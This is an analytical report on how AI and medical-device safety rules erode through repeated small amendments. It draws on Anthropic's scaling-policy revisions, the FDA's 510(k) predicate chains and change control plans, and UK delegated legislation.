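# Guarding against drift when AI safety standards are revised by lighter procedures

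## How safety rules are revised after adoption, and what counts as drift

AI safety standards are the laws, technical standards and company policies that set out how developers must test, secure and limit AI systems. They usually get the closest scrutiny when a legislature, committee or company first adopts them. Later changes tend to be made through lighter procedures, which involve fewer people, less time or less publicity.

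On 14 May 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safeguards against catastrophic risks from those models. The footnote concerns the ASL-3 security standard, which aims to stop thieves from copying a trained model. The old wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard's scope. The new wording excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic (2026) lists the change in its version history as "a minor revision", and it may have been one, depending on how many employees count as sophisticated. A series of such changes, each approved on its own, is a larger worry.

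### Why lighter procedures exist

Full legislation is slow. The European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law, and several generations of models were released and superseded in that time. In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued for something quicker, writing that progress in AI calls for a way of testing frontier models that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). He proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, and by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body of that kind.

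A rule that nobody can update also fails. Some AI laws apply to models based on their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, and a common threshold is 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year fell below this threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish argued that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, so a law that relied on 10^26 alone could miss capable models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and has recommended a threshold ten times lower since June 2026.

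It is debatable how outdated the old number is. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the disclosure as bad news for any international agreement that depends on verifying compute. Someone pointed out in reply that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more than 10^26.

Safety limits would still need updates even if they used a better measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but notes that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A limit based on loss alone would therefore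 not account for what the second stage adds, and someone would have to adjust it as training methods changed.

### Three routes of revision

Most changes to safety rules after adoption are made in one of three ways. These are fairly similar across countries and organisations, though the details vary.

| Route | Who proposes | Who approves | Who hears of it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
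| Delegated legislation | The minister, agency or commission that holds the power | Usually the same body; sometimes the legislature must also vote | The public, through official publication and often a consultation | The legislature; a court, if the measure exceeds the power granted |
| Revision by a standards body | A member organisation or a technical committee | The members, by vote | Committee members throughout; the public when a draft opens for comment | A large enough minority of the voting members |
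| New version of a company policy | The company's staff or executives | Its executives or board | Anyone who reads the company's website | The board, or a body to which the company has given a veto |

In delegated legislation, a law sets the principles and leaves details, such as numerical limits or lists of covered products, to a government or agency. EU delegated acts are one example. Many of these measures take effect unless the legislature objects within a set period, and the legislature can usually only accept or reject the whole text. A member who dislikes one line of an otherwise useful update must therefore accept that line or oppose the whole update.

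In a standards body, experts draft the standard, and many of them work for firms that will have to meet it. Outsiders can often comment on a draft, but this takes technical knowledge and a lot of time, and many bodies charge for the finished text. Yet if a law refers to whichever edition of a standard is current, a new edition changes what the law requires in practice without a vote by legislators.

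Revision by a company involves the fewest outsiders. According to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), the large laboratories write their own thresholds, run their own tests, grade their own compliance and can revise the whole framework at will. A company can limit its own discretion to some degree. For example, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of the company's board, request outside review of the company's risk reports. This provides a check on how Anthropic applies the policy, but the company could remove the provision by the same procedure it used to add it.

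### What counts as drift

Drift is a net loss of protection, measured against the original rule, that builds up over several revisions. A loss counts as drift only if nobody approving the revisions asked how much of the original protection would remain. Drift does not require bad faith; everyone who drafted an amendment may have believed it was harmless.

A justified correction can look the same on paper as drift, because both may delete or loosen a requirement. But a correction removes something that was protecting nobody, or repairs an error, and the evidence supports the reasons for it. Some corrections are easy to recognize, as when Anthropic reworded one of its capability thresholds in April 2026 after readers noticed that the phrase about doubling the rate of AI progress could also refer to researchers' productivity. A harder case is from October 2024, when the company reported that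 it had finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline. It lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse. Whether that was a correction depends on how much more capable a model can become in six months and how much better the slower tests are, and neither can be determined from the wording of the amendment.

Open repeal also removes protection, sometimes far more than drift does, and it may be the wrong decision, but the people making it know what they are deciding. In 1996, for example, Congress replaced the American cash welfare programme for poor families by statute after a public fight, and opponents knew what they were opposing.

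### Policy drift, and where the term came from

In this report, "drift" means the erosion of a rule by amendment. Political scientists already use the word for something close to the opposite, where a rule keeps its wording while the world around it changes. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, applied it to changes in a policy's effect that occur "without significant changes in those policies' structure". The 10^26 threshold is a clear example, since nobody amended it and it now covers fewer of the models it was written to cover. This report calls Hacker's concept "policy drift".

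Hacker's main example shows that policy drift can be deliberate. In 1974 the US Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, a law mostly about pensions. A clause that almost nobody noticed exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Most health plans had previously pooled medical risks across many firms, but companies now rushed to set up exempt plans of their own. After that, they only had to prevent any revision of the clause, which they managed fairly easily. As the number of uninsured Americans rose, the states could do less and less about it. An easier way of updating the law might have helped.

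*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, a 2009 chapter by Mahoney and Thelen, describes four kinds of gradual change. Displacement replaces old rules with new ones. Layering attaches amendments or additions to rules that stay in place. Policy drift changes a rule's impact through neglect, and conversion reinterprets an unchanged rule to serve a new purpose. Layering is the closest to drift by amendment, since each new element may be small and the small changes "can accumulate, leading to a big change over the long run". Mahoney and Thelen's opening example of gradual change is the British House of Lords. Parliament never abolished the chamber, but it cut its powers in 1911, added life members in 1958 and removed most of the hereditary ones around 2000, which produced a very different institution. Layering can strengthen or weaken rules. Drift, as the term is used for safety rules, is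 layering that lowers protection without anyone having weighed the total effect.

Hacker expects layering where the political setting allows new measures but the existing policy resists reinterpretation. Mahoney and Thelen expect it where defenders of the original rule are strong enough to prevent its removal but unable to stop additions. Lighter procedures plausibly create both conditions, because the statute or headline commitment stays hard to repeal while the details beneath it become easy to amend. These procedures can remedy policy drift by keeping a rule current, but their speed also makes it easier to weaken the rule through repeated amendments.

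### How small changes accumulate

Drift probably occurs most often because reviewers compare a new version with the one it replaces. That is the document in force, and the redline, the copy that marks every edit, starts from it. A requirement removed in version 2 therefore leaves no mark in the redline between versions 2 and 3. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, describes a case. Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to define its fourth tier of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time a model reached the third. By May 2025 a model had reached the third tier, but the policy contained no public definition of the fourth. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the tiers worked. The company's main version history did not explicitly flag the removal. A linked redline discussed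 it, but a reader had to know which two versions to compare.

A revision can also replace a precise term with a discretionary one, such as "every three months" with "at appropriate intervals". Outsiders can check a three-month interval against a calendar, but only someone inside the organisation can judge whether an interval is appropriate. Conduct may not change for a year or two, but it can then loosen without an amendment, so the loosening never appears in a redline. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of unemployment benefits reserved for people who are "actively seeking work", a condition whose strictness depends on the officials who apply it. Discretion can also make a rule stronger. The US Congress created a weak Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964, more or less by design, and its officials, working with civil rights groups and the courts, stretched the law into one of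 the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Either way, readers can no longer tell from the text how much protection remains.

A threshold may change as a product approaches it. While the limit is far off, complying with it takes no effort and few people argue about its exact position. Once a product is about to cross it, the burden is immediate, and the people who would bear it have a strong reason to reread the definition. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic announced on 22 May 2025 that it had applied the ASL-3 standards to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had amended its footnote eight days earlier. Such timing is only suggestive, because engineers also learn what a requirement involves in the last weeks before a threshold, so honest corrections will cluster there as well. Thresholds also sometimes become stricter.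 Anthropic expects its proposed cut in the compute threshold to bring more of its own models under regulation, and to affect it more than most of its rivals.

In the remaining mechanism, the baseline is what other companies do. A competitor clause lets a company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them, and The AI Downside reports that OpenAI has added one to its framework. A single such clause affects only the company that has it, but if several companies have one, the first to relax its safeguards gives the second a reason to do the same, and the second gives the third. Each can truthfully say that it is no laxer than its competitors, even as safeguards weaken across the industry. There is some evidence that companies have moved in the same direction. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports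 a third-party review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Imitation would explain that finding, but so would commercial pressure acting on each company separately.

### The arithmetic of small losses

Suppose that a revision keeps 95% of the protection that a rule gave before it. Few reviewers would object to a loss of one part in twenty. After ten such revisions the remaining share is

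0.95^10 ≈ 0.60,

or about 60% of the original. After fourteen it is below half. At no step did anyone approve a loss of 40%.

This calculation assumes that the losses are equal, independent and all in the same direction. Real revisions are seldom equal. Nine changes that each keep 99%, together with one that keeps 65.5%, also leave about 60%, but in that case a single amendment did nearly all the damage, and reviewing it carefully would have been enough. Equal small losses are harder for a reviewer to catch because no version stands out.

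Independence means that each revision removes 5% of whatever is left, regardless of what the others removed. Two amendments that exempt the same group of employees remove less than the formula implies. Safeguards that back each other up raise a different problem. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, independently of each other, 1% of attacks get past both. If a revision lets each filter miss 15%, 2.25% get past both. The pair still stops almost 99% as many attacks as before, but more than twice as many succeed. Whether a revision is called minor can depend on which of these two measures is used.

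Revisions that strengthen the rule enter the product as factors above one. If seven of the ten revisions each keep 95% of the rule's strength and the other three each add 5%, about 81% remains. With five of each, about 99% remains, so a policy that moves in both directions can go through many versions and end roughly where it began. A rule that has fallen to 60% after a long run of losses needs to be strengthened by about 67% to return to its starting point.

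Protection is rarely a single quantity, although the argument so far treats it as one. Anthropic's footnote narrowed which thieves one standard must stop, and version 3.2 of the same policy added a route to outside review. Nobody has a common measure for comparing those two changes. The 60% figure is best read as an illustration of how approvals can compound, since no one has measured such a rate for any actual rule.

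### Questions to ask of each case

Telling drift apart from correction and repeal takes the same few facts in every field:

- What changed, measured against the first version as well as the previous one? This includes changes that made the rule stronger.
- By what procedure did it change, and did anyone with the power to refuse look at the cumulative effect?
- Who noticed, and when? A regulator who objects to a draft is in a different position from a journalist who finds the change a year later.
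- Did harm follow? Injuries and recalls can answer this in older fields. For catastrophic risks from AI the absence of harm so far is weak evidence, because a weakened safeguard may go untested for years.
- Did anything stop or reverse the change, such as an expiry date, a duty to disclose or a ban on lowering the standard?

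## Medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices

For half a century the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged most new medical devices by comparing them with older ones. A company shows that its product resembles a device already sold in the country, and once the FDA clears the product, another company can use it for comparison. Protection can therefore weaken without any change to the law, because in practice the standard is an earlier device, which the applicant chooses.

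### How the 510(k) route works

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices into three classes by risk. Toothbrushes are in class I and infusion pumps in class II. Class III holds high-risk devices, including many implants. Congress intended these to go through premarket approval, in which a company must show that the device itself is safe and effective. No other route requires clinical data. Yet even premarket approval does not always involve randomized trials, according to Rita Redberg, a UCSF cardiologist who studies device regulation (UCSF, 2013).

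Most class II devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company names a predicate, which is a device already legally on the market, and the FDA checks that the new device has the same intended use. The FDA then compares the technology of the two devices. If it differs, the agency checks whether the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If they don't, it checks whether the evidence shows that the new device performs as well as the predicate. If so, the FDA declares the two "substantially equivalent" and the company can start selling the new device.

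The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older device, in a chain going back to products on sale before 1976, many of which nobody ever assessed for safety. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg explain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) that a finding of equivalence means only that the FDA deems a device "no less safe and no less effective than a predicate". A predicate that its maker voluntarily withdrew from sale stays eligible unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. Small differences can also add up along the chain, as they do when reviewers check each revision of a rule only against the previous version.

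A transitional rule let high-risk devices join such chains. Under the 1976 law, existing types of class III device could use the 510(k) route until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required premarket approval. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for making these decisions. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, cites a government audit which found that the FDA reviewed 342 class III submissions through the 510(k) route from 2003 to 2007 and cleared 228. The agency received only 217 original applications for premarket approval in the same period. At the end of 2012, 19 types of class III device could still use the lighter route. This is policy drift in Hacker's sense, since the temporary exception outlived its purpose without an amendment.

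### The DePuy hip implant

In a total hip replacement, a surgeon replaces the ball at the top of the thigh bone and the socket it turns in. Metal-on-metal hips were among the 19 types, and DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold one called the ASR XL. DePuy's submission, included in Innolitics' copy of the FDA file, *K080991*, lists seven predicates and no clinical data. DePuy described the change as the addition of larger cup sizes. The new metal heads measured 57 to 63 millimetres across. The FDA had cleared heads of 39 to 55 millimetres with an earlier ASR cup in August 2005. The agency received the new submission on 7 April 2008 and cleared the device on 2 July.

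Ardaugh and colleagues worked backwards from that clearance, using the FDA's database and papers from its Freedom of Information office. They found 95 ancestor devices spanning more than five decades, including 52 socket components and 15 heads and sleeves. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reported in *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) that the claim of equivalence ultimately rested on three metal hips from before 1976: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Their makers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients who had them needed repeat surgery far more often than patients with other hips.

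The ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large head each resembled something in an earlier device, but according to Ardaugh and colleagues no predicate had combined them. They called this a "split predicate". They presumably meant predicates from outside the ASR family, since DePuy's file presents the 2008 product as an extension of the smaller ASR cups.

In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL hips had needed revision surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. Wear between the metal surfaces released cobalt and chromium particles, which can inflame and damage the surrounding tissue. According to *Living with a recalled implant*, a study of patients' experiences, about 93,000 people worldwide received some type of ASR hip between July 2003 and the recall in August 2010. DePuy had already withdrawn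 the ASR XL in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand. In May 2011 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products were performing, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

The joint registries noticed the problem. According to a timeline in *Framing the failure of medical implants*, the Australian registry reported high revision rates for the ASR in 2007, the year before the FDA cleared the larger sizes. Ardaugh and colleagues date its first report on the ASR XL itself to September 2008, two months after clearance. The registries had a better comparison because they compared the ASR with all conventional hip replacements, and the excess of repeat operations was visible after nine months. The FDA's procedure compared it with other metal hips and did not require anyone to check how metal hips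 as a group were performing.

The case fits the definition of drift only in part. Many small steps added up to a device that nobody had examined as a whole. But the chain of comparisons also started from implants with poor records, so a perfect copy of the McKee-Farrar would have passed the same test. Stricter review in 2008 would also have come late, because the smaller ASR cups already had clearance. The missing safeguard was the premarket approval that Congress had intended in 1976. A 2012 law made it easier for the FDA to end the transitional exception, and in February 2016 the agency required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips.

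Surgical meshes have the same sort of ancestry as hip implants. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* found no public clinical data for any of the 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two dated from before 1976, the FDA's database had no summary for six, and the summaries for the other three mentioned bench tests without giving details or results.

### Recalls among devices with recalled predicates

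Two papers in the same January 2023 issue of the medical journal JAMA tested whether problems with a predicate are associated with problems in the devices that cite it. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) examined 156 devices cleared through the 510(k) route that had a class I recall between 2017 and 2021. (Class I is the most serious class of recall, with a high probability of grave harm or death, but the lowest-risk class of device.) They could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, of which 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a class I recall. Later devices that the FDA had authorized on the basis of predicates with class I recalls were 6.4 times as likely to have a class I recall themselves as matched controls (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

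*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger sample, 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, and counted class II recalls too. By the end of 2020, companies had recalled 11.4% of the devices. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none. Only 0.8% of the sample, about 280 devices, had predicates with that many recalls, and the confidence interval was wide (2.8 to 15.8 points). Devices that cited more predicates also had slightly more recalls, as one would expect if split predicates are a problem.

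Neither result shows that the choice of predicate caused the later recall. Some kinds of device are more dangerous than others, and a new ventilator will naturally cite an old one. The same company may also have made both in a factory with the same weaknesses. Matching and statistical controls reduce these problems but do not remove them. Both papers also focus on the link between a device and its predicates, so they provide little evidence about how much risk builds up over a chain as long as the ASR XL's.

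Premarket approval does not seem to solve the problem either. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, compared the two routes across 28,556 devices from 2008 to 2017. The 510(k) route accounted for 97% of the recalled devices, but it also accounts for most devices. Compared with 510(k) devices, those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall (the rate at which recalls occur over time) and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. This is probably because premarket approval handles the most dangerous products, which would fail more often whatever the FDA did. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reported that over a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved in the past decade had serious recalls. The researchers found no consistent features that would have identified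 those devices beforehand, and suggested closer surveillance after approval.

### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

By then the FDA had received harsher advice than any in these papers. It had asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, to review the 510(k) route, and the institute's committee reported in July 2011. The committee concluded that a test of equivalence could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness, and that adjusting the test would not fix this, because most predicates had never passed such a screen. It recommended designing a replacement, but did not conclude that the devices already on the market were generally unsafe.

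Jeffrey Shuren, who then ran the FDA's device centre, replied that the agency did not want to abolish the route but was open to improving it. AdvaMed, the main trade association, rejected the report, objecting that it would replace a working system with one that nobody had specified or tried. Shuren accepted part of the criticism: in 2012 he told Bloomberg News, as RAPS reported, that the law required his staff to accept voluntarily withdrawn devices as predicates, and that he wanted this loophole closed.

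Later evidence gives some support to both sides. The industry would probably cite the fact that most cleared devices have never been recalled, but recalls reveal only the failures that somebody detects. The committee's argument does not depend on recall rates, because equivalence to an untested device does not show that a new device is safe.

### AI devices and their predicates

Most medical AI devices are cleared through this system. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices cleared through 2023. Of these, 668 came through the 510(k) route, and only six had reported a randomized trial. The total number of devices has more than doubled since. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts it at about 1,450, while *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, reports over 1,500 as of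 June 2026. Most of these devices interpret medical images.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives the most detailed count of predicates for AI devices, but only for 2024. The 155 AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route that year relied on 141 different primary predicates. About a third of these predicates (50) did not use AI, while the other 91 did. All but four of the predicates had also come through the 510(k) route. The chains are fairly scattered for now, with only 14 predicates serving more than one of the year's devices, and no single product has a role like that of the most-copied surgical meshes. The count does not show how many generations of predicates lie behind each device.

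A comparison with a non-AI predicate can be sound if the company tests how well the new software reads images, but companies may not always do this thoroughly. Lee and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), studied 950 AI devices authorized up to November 2024 and found recalls for 60 of them, or about 6%. Most of the recalls involved products without clinical validation. A summary by the American Hospital Association, *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), reports that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization and that diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. The 6% recall rate is lower than the 11.4% that Everhart and colleagues found for 510(k) devices in general, but many of the AI devices were new and had had less time to fail.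 Gradual failures may also go uncounted. *AEGIS* points out that a slow decline in accuracy is not a reportable event, so it will not appear in the FDA's database of adverse events.

### Predetermined change control plans

AI devices raise a further problem because their makers want to retrain them after clearance, and each significant change would normally need a new submission. Under a predetermined change control plan, the company describes its intended changes in advance, the FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can later make those changes without a new submission. Covington (2026) notes that the FDA began accepting such plans in 2020, more than two years before Congress authorized them in December 2022.

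The agency set out what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, with its target performance. It also covers how often updates will occur, whether software will make them automatically, and whether they will apply to every copy of the device or vary between hospitals or patients.
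- The *modification protocol* sets out the method for each change: how the company will collect data and keep test data separate, how it will retrain the model, what results the new version must reach, and how users will learn of the update.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including the risk of bias, one by one and in combination.

The FDA wants a short list of specific, testable changes, and every change must stay within the device's intended use. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) gives some of the agency's examples. A plan could let a company retrain patient-monitoring software to produce fewer false alarms, but not add a new kind of prediction. It could extend a tool for examining skin lesions to more smartphones with adequate cameras, but not turn a tool for clinicians into one for patients.

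Two of the recommendations address the weakness of checking a version only against the one before it. The company should test each update against both the original device and the latest modified version. If it wants to change the plan itself, which usually takes a new submission, the FDA asks for a marked-up copy showing the changes from the authorized plan, where practicable. The guidance is not binding, so a company may propose another method, but it must follow its plan once the FDA has authorized it. The company must not market an update that fails its preset criteria, and it risks seizure of its product or an injunction if it departs from the plan.

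The U.S. Code also allows the FDA to compare a new device only with the version of the predicate that the agency cleared or approved before any changes under the plan. A competitor therefore cannot cite an updated version that the agency has never reviewed. The FDA may clear a plan only if the device would remain substantially equivalent to its original predicate, so the company's own updates cannot change the basis for comparison either.

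This rule keeps the baseline fixed through any number of updates, but only until the next clearance. When a company files a new 510(k) submission for a device that already includes changes made under a plan, and the FDA clears it, the updated device becomes an eligible predicate. In that review, the agency looks at the device's current performance but "does not intend to re-review the adequacy" of the earlier changes. Brown and Szewczyk advise companies to consider timing their submissions accordingly. A long chain of AI devices could still form, although the FDA would have cleared each one.

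### How companies have used the plans

Companies have so far made little use of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), on either of two counts. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168, or about 17%. The two teams probably counted differently, since otherwise 2024 would account for 28 of the 43 plans.

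Dabek and colleagues saw this as a missed opportunity and suspected barriers that nobody has yet identified. One plausible barrier is that a plan covers only changes the company can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on the European Union's proposal to introduce similar plans, notes that developers of innovative AI often cannot foresee their changes. The same limit keeps a plan from becoming a general permission to revise. Disclosure is less complete than the guidance recommends. Of the plans that Dabek's team examined, 90% reported a list of modifications, 72% reported an impact assessment, and only 72% reported all the elements the team looked for.

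*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes in detail one update to Fibresolve, an AI system that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Its makers updated it under a plan authorized with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and the company also checked that it was "non-inferior" to the previous version in subgroups of patients. A non-inferiority test allows a small loss each time, and statisticians who work on drug trials call the build-up of such losses biocreep. The original targets limit how far Fibresolve's overall accuracy can decline in this way, but subgroups have less protection if the previous version is their only benchmark.

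Recall data cannot yet show whether updates made under plans are safer or riskier than updates that go through a new submission. At the 6% recall rate that Lee and colleagues found for AI devices, one would expect only two or three recalls among the 43 devices with a plan.

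## Delegated rules in the United Kingdom and South Korea

Medical device protection in the United States could weaken while the law stayed the same. With delegated legislation, by contrast, a government changes the law itself, using a power the legislature granted earlier. The United Kingdom has relied on this method for decades and has fairly good records of how Parliament handled the resulting rules. South Korea used it to settle central parts of a new AI safety law.

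### How Parliament approves a statutory instrument

Most delegated legislation in the UK takes the form of statutory instruments, usually made by ministers. Blackwell, in *Delegated Legislation*, a guide for the Hansard Society from around the end of 2015, put the number at more than 3,000 a year. Parliament scrutinised about 1,200 of them. The Act that grants a power also sets the procedure for using it, and there are two main ones, which the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments' *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* (2026) describes:

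- Under the *negative procedure*, an instrument becomes law when the minister signs it. Either House can annul it, usually within 40 days, by passing a motion known as a prayer.
- Under the *affirmative procedure*, Parliament must approve the instrument, in most cases while it is still a draft.

The negative procedure is far more common. By Blackwell's count, it covered 85% of the instruments before Parliament in the months after the May 2015 election.

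With a few exceptions, neither House can amend an instrument. The reasoning is that Parliament has delegated the decision to a minister and would be taking part of it back by rewriting the text. The Parliament Acts, which let the Commons override the Lords on most bills, do not apply to instruments, so an instrument that the Lords reject cannot take effect, as the House of Lords' *Delegated legislation* explains. Peers use this veto sparingly because the Commons is the elected house.

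MPs debate most affirmative instruments in small committees, for at most 90 minutes. The Institute for Government, a think tank, says these committees usually have 16 to 18 MPs, most of them not experts in the subject. Negative instruments are seldom debated at all. According to the House of Commons' *Sessional Returns* for 2016–17, committees considered 150 of 172 affirmative instruments and the full House considered another 10. Of 537 negative instruments, committees considered five and the full House none. This is partly because the government controls the Commons timetable, so MPs who want to annul an instrument need the government to find time for the debate.

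### What a low rejection rate proves

The Commons last annulled an instrument in October 1979. Ministers had made an order ending price controls on paraffin, which many households burned for heat, and MPs voted to annul it on 24 October. A week later the energy secretary, David Howell, revoked the order as the vote required and made a new one with the same effect on the same day. He told MPs that they could consider the question again and added, "In the meantime, paraffin retail prices remain uncontrolled" (Hansard, 1979).

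Blackwell counted 11 rejections by the Commons and seven by the Lords since 1950, including two votes to delay. Lord Judge, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, found 17 rejections out of about 170,000 instruments, or about one in 10,000 (Mitchell, *The dangers of delegated legislation*). The exact count is uncertain because, as a minister warned peers in 2002, nobody had gathered the figures systematically until recently (Hansard, 2002), but a few missing cases would hardly change the rate.

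The rate alone does not show that Parliament has no influence, because ministers may drop an instrument they expect Parliament to reject, or change it before a vote. In the session that began in May 2015, departments had withdrawn 15 instruments by the time Blackwell wrote, while the Lords had voted to delay two and the Commons had rejected none. But a withdrawal is not always a concession, since some instruments contain mistakes. Departments issued 27 other instruments that session to correct earlier errors. Hansard Society's *Scrutiny of Statutory Instruments in the spotlight following Supreme Court judgement* describes a 2019 case in which the government withdrew a draft before any vote and replaced it with an instrument that took effect at once.

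The Joint Committee's work provides better evidence of early correction. The committee examined 1,324 instruments in the 2024–26 session and reported problems or unclear points in 138. Only one of the 138 was a draft under the affirmative procedure. Departments routinely send such drafts to the committee's lawyers first, and can fix them before Parliament sees them. However, the committee checks only technical quality, such as whether the minister had the power to make the rule and whether the drafting is sound. It does not assess policy, so it would have no grounds to report a well-drafted instrument that halved a safety limit if the minister had the power to make that change.

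The rejection rate for negative instruments is almost meaningless because so few reach a vote. How often objecting members get a debate is a more useful measure. In the months after the 2015 election, members tabled 12 prayers (motions to annul an instrument), and Parliament debated four. Even a successful objection can backfire. After the Lords delayed the government's tax credit regulations in October 2015, the government set up a review of their power to block instruments. Blackwell argued that removing the veto would strengthen ministers rather than the Commons.

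Under some powers, Parliament must approve the first set of regulations, but every later set takes the negative procedure. The Lords Constitution Committee, in UK Parliament's *The Legislative Process*, warned that a later set could make wide-ranging changes with "negligible parliamentary scrutiny". This is close to the worst arrangement for guarding against drift, since amendments to the original rule usually take effect without a vote.

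Commencement regulations normally just set the date on which part of an Act takes effect. Neither House votes on them, although the Joint Committee checks their technical quality. The Hansard Society's *Prisoner release* describes how ministers used them in 2026 to exclude people convicted of certain offences from an early release scheme that Parliament had approved in the Sentencing Act. This change made release stricter, and ministers may intend it to be temporary, but they could use the same route to leave out a protection.

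### Henry VIII powers and AI

A Henry VIII power allows a minister to amend an Act of Parliament by regulation. The name refers to the king's reputation for ruling by proclamation. Such powers matter for drift because they let ministers use the procedures above to change the text of a settled Act.

UK ministers already have delegated powers over automated decisions. Until 5 February 2026, data protection law generally prohibited organisations from making legally or similarly significant decisions about people by computer alone. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that prohibition with a more permissive system based on safeguards. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Parliament made this change openly, in a statute, so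 it was not drift, even if it reduced protection.

Drift could begin with the definitions. The new rules apply to a decision only if no human was meaningfully involved in it. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* points out that the Act leaves "meaningful" undefined and lets the Secretary of State clarify the threshold by regulation. Ministers can also specify which decisions count as significant. If a regulation accepted a few seconds of review by an employee as meaningful involvement, many decisions would lose the safeguards even though the list of safeguards had not changed. A more demanding definition would bring more decisions under the safeguards.

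A newer power deals with chatbots. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires search engines and services on which users share content to tackle illegal material. It does not cover chatbots that answer only from their underlying model, without offering search or letting users share content. In March 2026 the government proposed letting ministers extend the Act to these chatbots by regulation. The proposal was an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law on 29 April, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

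The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) sets out what the clause, as first tabled, would allow. Ministers could:

- choose which generative AI services to regulate, exempt some types, and set thresholds below which a service escapes;
- impose duties that correspond to, or resemble, the Act's existing duties on illegal content and on reporting child sexual abuse;
- give the regulator, Ofcom, matching powers to gather information and enforce the rules.

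Ministers could use the power only to reduce the risk of harm to UK users from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI to commit or assist certain serious offences. The affirmative procedure would apply to all regulations made under the power, not only the first set. The government argued that it could not write the duties into the bill because it had not finished consulting, and that waiting for another suitable bill would take too long.

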